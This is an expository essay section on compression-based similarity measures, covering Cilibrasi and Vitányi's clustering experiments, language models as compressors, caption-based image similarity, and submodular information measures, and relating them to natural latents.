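In *Clustering by Compression* (2005), Cilibrasi and Vitányi compared 24 mammal species by their mitochondrial genomes, which are each about 17,000 letters long. They calculated the NCD of every pair with the compressor PPMZ. They then used a program to search for the tree that best fitted these distances, scoring each tree from 0 to 1 by how it arranged every set of four species. The best tree scored 0.996.

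| Pair | NCD |
|---|---|
| Brown bear and polar bear | 0.269 |
| Chimpanzee and pygmy chimpanzee | 0.441 |
| Chimpanzee and human | 0.667 |
| Chimpanzee and cow | 0.926 |
| Chimpanzee and rat | 0.933 |
| Chimpanzee and carp | 0.954 |

Close relatives stand out, but most distances are between 0.9 and 1, so the deeper branches depend on small differences. The tree put primates closer to the group that includes cows, whales and cats than to rodents, which most biologists then thought correct. It also put marsupials with egg-laying mammals. An earlier run with 20 species had produced the same grouping of primates, rodents and the cow group whether the compressor was gzip, bzip2 or PPMZ. Larger studies of nuclear DNA have since favoured grouping primates with rodents instead, and marsupials with other mammals that bear live young. Agreement between compressors is therefore evidence about what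 the files share, but not necessarily about ancestry.

Other experiments by Cilibrasi and Vitányi show that the strongest shared feature can change, and that it is not always the one the experimenters were looking for. Novels by five Russian authors clustered perfectly by author in the original Russian, but partly by translator in English translation. When Cilibrasi and Vitányi compared 16 languages using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English clustered with the Romance languages because of its many words of Latin origin.

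They also ran a test with a known answer. They made 22 files of 80 kilobytes of random bytes, then copied different combinations of random one-kilobyte blocks into them. Distances computed with bzip2 grouped the files by the blocks they shared, as expected. These files resemble the earlier example of natural latents, in which strings share a common block r.

### Language models as compressors

The best text compressors today use neural networks. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and arithmetic coding can then store the one that actually comes next in about log 1/p bits, where p is its probability. Better predictions therefore give smaller files. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that language models compress Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. On one gigabyte of Wikipedia, according to Hurwitz and colleagues, gzip produces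 a file of about 323 megabytes, while the leading program in September 2026 reached about 97 megabytes, including the program itself.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good models of this kind are equivalent to good compressors that meet a monotonicity condition. The condition is necessary if and only if a version of one-way functions exists, so the difficulty with time limits described in the previous section also arises here.

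A stronger compressor may not give better distances, even though its file sizes are closer to K. The NCD subtracts one size from another, so improving the sizes by different amounts can make the difference less accurate. Cilibrasi and Vitányi noted this possibility but did not observe it in their experiments. Hurwitz and colleagues have since warned that language models give unpredictable results when used to classify texts by NCD. They think this probably happens because two texts joined end to end are unlike anything in the training data, so the model makes poor use of the first text when predicting the second.

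A trained model also contains much background information. If two articles both mention the capital of France and the model can already predict the name, compressing the articles together saves few bits on that name. The model's distances are therefore closer to those based on K(x|w), where w is what the model has learned, than to those based on K(x). The same is true for the observer whose reference machine had a million bits wired in.

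For these reasons, researchers still use ordinary file compressors to measure similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the compressor PPMd to study language models. It treats the distances as rough measurements, because PPMd reads from left to right and can compress xy to a different size from yx. In their tests, Hurwitz and colleagues found compression methods about as accurate as conventional methods in general and clearly better at recognising malware. But changing a compression method's design could raise its accuracy by as much as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

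### Two prints of the same picture

Images cause a more basic problem. Achille and colleagues combined one ink drawing with two different paper textures, so that the results looked like two prints of the same picture. The lossless image compressor they used, JPEG XL, cannot compress two images together, so they assumed that joint compression would save the full compressed size of the drawing. Even with this generous assumption, the NCD between the prints was 97.1%, which counts them as almost entirely different.

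They prove that this happens whenever random detail outweighs a simple picture. Suppose a picture has a million black or white pixels and takes 10,000 bits to describe, and each of two copies has a random 11% of its pixels flipped. The flips in each copy take about 500,000 bits to describe, so each copy takes about 510,000 bits and the two together take about 1,010,000. Their distance is 500,000/510,000, or about 0.98. For an equally simple picture with 100 million pixels, the distance is about 0.9998.

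Natural latents do not have this problem. The picture is a natural latent of its two copies at any resolution, just as the song is a natural latent of the scratched recordings. The two copies always share 10,000 bits, but the distance divides those bits by a total that grows with the resolution. The earlier case of noisy copies of a patternless string was different, because nobody could tell which bits were errors.

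A practical compressor cannot use this, because it cannot separate the drawing from the paper. Achille and colleagues therefore compare images through captions. They have a model describe each image in captions of increasing length, and measure how much better an image's own captions fit it than the other image's captions do. In their example of a small Fiat and a Ferrari, "Italian car brand" describes both, while "Red Fiat 500 car" fits only the Fiat. The longer the captions have to be to distinguish two images, the more similar the images are.

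They tested the caption method against human judgments on a scale where 100 means ranking all pairs in the same order as people do. On pairs of images it scored 81.4, compared with 72.1 for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. An earlier method that compares the continuations a language model would write scored 81.5. On seven sets of sentence pairs, the caption method averaged 67.3 and the earlier method 65.3, while a model trained specifically to tell sentences apart reached 76.3. In a test of choosing the right caption for an image, the caption method matched or beat the models trained on that task in four of seven categories. It did much worse than the best of them at detecting an extra object in a caption, with 77.0% correct compared with 93.1%.

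The result depends on what the captioning model is asked to describe. Achille and colleagues compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The two pictures of Notre-Dame are closer when they ask for content, and the two paintings are closer when they ask for style. They consider this useful, since no single choice of descriptions is correct. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, high agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that the categories come from the images, because the captions are in a human language and the model learned from human writing.

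In *Local Compositional Complexity*, Mahon (2025) tries to separate structure from noise without captions. The method groups similar pixels into clusters, then groups small patches of the image, and so on. The cluster centres and labels form the structured part of the description, and the rest is the corrections needed to recover the exact image. A program searches for the shortest total description, and the length of its structured part is the score. For text, a codebook of repeated strings replaces the clusters.

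Random text scored zero, although it had the longest total description, and highly repetitive text scored very low. Articles in English, German and Irish scored much higher. Photographs scored higher than stripes, and stripes higher than random pixels. Mahon also tested the Arecibo message, 1,679 bits that astronomers broadcast into space. The bits form a picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23. That arrangement scored highest, and the only other one that scored clearly higher than random bits had nearly the same shape.

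Mahon's score avoids the difficulty that most strings have no structure under a sufficiently general class of models, but only because Mahon fixed the class beforehand. Mahon chose nested groups of neighbouring parts because human language and vision seem to work that way, and has no proof that the score is high exactly when people would find a message. The score also applies to one object at a time, so it does not measure what two objects have in common.

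### Which theorems survive

A distance that works in practice may still lack the mathematical properties that the theory of natural latents needs. Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures*, work out which properties are enough. Let R be a measure that gives a number to every collection of objects. It is *submodular* if, for any two collections S and T,

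R(S) + R(T) ≥ R(S ∪ T) + R(S ∩ T)

Adding an object to a collection must increase the measure by no more than adding it to part of that collection would. The measure must also be zero for an empty collection and never fall when objects are added. Shannon entropy and the number of different meaningful words in a set of texts both meet these conditions, and K meets them up to a logarithmic term.

One then defines R(x|y) as R(x,y) − R(y), which makes the chain rule true by definition. Submodularity ensures that shared information is never negative. Steudel and colleagues prove that the three forms of the Markov condition are equivalent for every such measure. The condition holds if the objects' separate inputs are independent and no object contains anything, as measured by R, beyond what its causes and its own input contain. When R is a word count, the second requirement means that authors use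 only words from their own vocabularies and from the texts that influenced them.

The uniqueness bound for natural latents survives too. The proof for entropies at the beginning used only the chain rule and these inequalities, so for any submodular measure

R(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(x₁:x₂|Λ) + R(Λ′|x₁) + R(Λ′|x₂)

Suppose one text uses 400 different words and another uses 500, with 150 in common. The list of those 150 words is a natural latent, because it accounts for all the words the texts share and each text contains every word on it. Under this measure, any two texts have a natural latent, unlike the line and the point. But two texts that tell the same story in different languages may share no words.

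For compression, Steudel and colleagues use a measure that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced. It is the number of pieces produced by going through a string from left to right and cutting off a piece as soon as it no longer matches anything earlier. The string 000100101100110 becomes 0, 001, 00101, 10011 and a final 0, so its measure is 5. If the order of the strings is fixed, shared information can fall below zero by at most one piece. Changing the order can cause larger errors. Steudel and colleagues expect these to be negligible for long strings but do not prove a bound.

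The Lempel–Ziv measure keeps the chain rule where time-bounded complexity loses it, but it can miss that one string is computable from another. If y is the output of a one-way function applied to a random x, the two strings will have hardly any long stretches in common. They are then unrelated in both directions under this measure, with no asymmetry to reflect that y can be computed from x.

In one experiment, Steudel and colleagues took English texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and used Google's translator to turn each into another European language and back. They did this twice more, each time starting from the latest English version, to produce a chain of four texts. A standard algorithm then searched for pairs of texts that shared little information once others were known. It recovered the chain every time, but not which text in each linked pair came from the other. A second measure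 of information, based on the size of a small grammar that generates the text, also worked but needed a different threshold for each starting text.

They also built sets of four strings from passages of *Anna Karenina*, placing some passages in more than one string. The algorithm recovered the pattern of links in almost every run with the Lempel–Ziv measure, and less often with the grammar measure. They conditioned every measurement on another passage of 5,000 characters, because even separate passages of English share common words and phrases. This background passage serves the same purpose as the code for human DNA in the comparison of two genomes.

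### What changes with the compressor

Steudel and colleagues compare choosing a compressor to choosing a universal machine. The choice of compressor matters more, because gzip cannot simulate bzip2 and so the invariance theorem does not apply. Two compressors' estimates of shared information can therefore differ by nearly the size of a whole file. For the two copies of the 100-kilobyte random file, a compressor that searches further back than gzip would count all the information as shared.

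The method does not depend on one particular compressor, and ordinary compressors often agree on suitable data. Cilibrasi and Vitányi clustered 36 pieces of jazz, rock and classical music, and each genre's part of the tree contained ten of its twelve pieces. Two of the four pieces from Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* ended up away from the other classical pieces, and the same thing happened when they changed the compressor. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a comparison of 25 compressors on six biological data sets, in which PPMd did best on general data and GenCompress did best on DNA.

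Changing how the objects are written down can do more damage. Cilibrasi and Vitányi say that the method is bound to fail for texts by the same author if some are in Unicode and others in an older 8-bit format. A short program converts one format to the other, so K barely changes, but an ordinary compressor doesn't contain that program. For a similar reason, they compared music as lists of notes instead of sound recordings. Agreement between compressors therefore depends partly on a person first putting the data into a form where similar things look similar.

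None of these experiments tests for a natural latent. Clustering uses distances between pairs and produces no candidate summary. The chain of translations comes closest, because the algorithm checks whether a middle text accounts for what its neighbours share, which is mediation. But Steudel and colleagues did not check redundancy, which would require recovering the middle text from each neighbour alone.

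A good first test would use several of the files with random blocks, chosen so that they have only one block in common, and take that block as the summary Λ. Redundancy means that appending Λ to any of the files should add almost nothing to its compressed size. Mediation means that the size of Λ plus the extra size of each file given Λ should be close to the compressed size of all the files together. Passing both tests would establish a natural latent only for the patterns that the compressor detects. For example, an ordinary compressor would detect nothing in common between the line and the point, so the empty summary would pass both tests even though the two share 1,000 bits.
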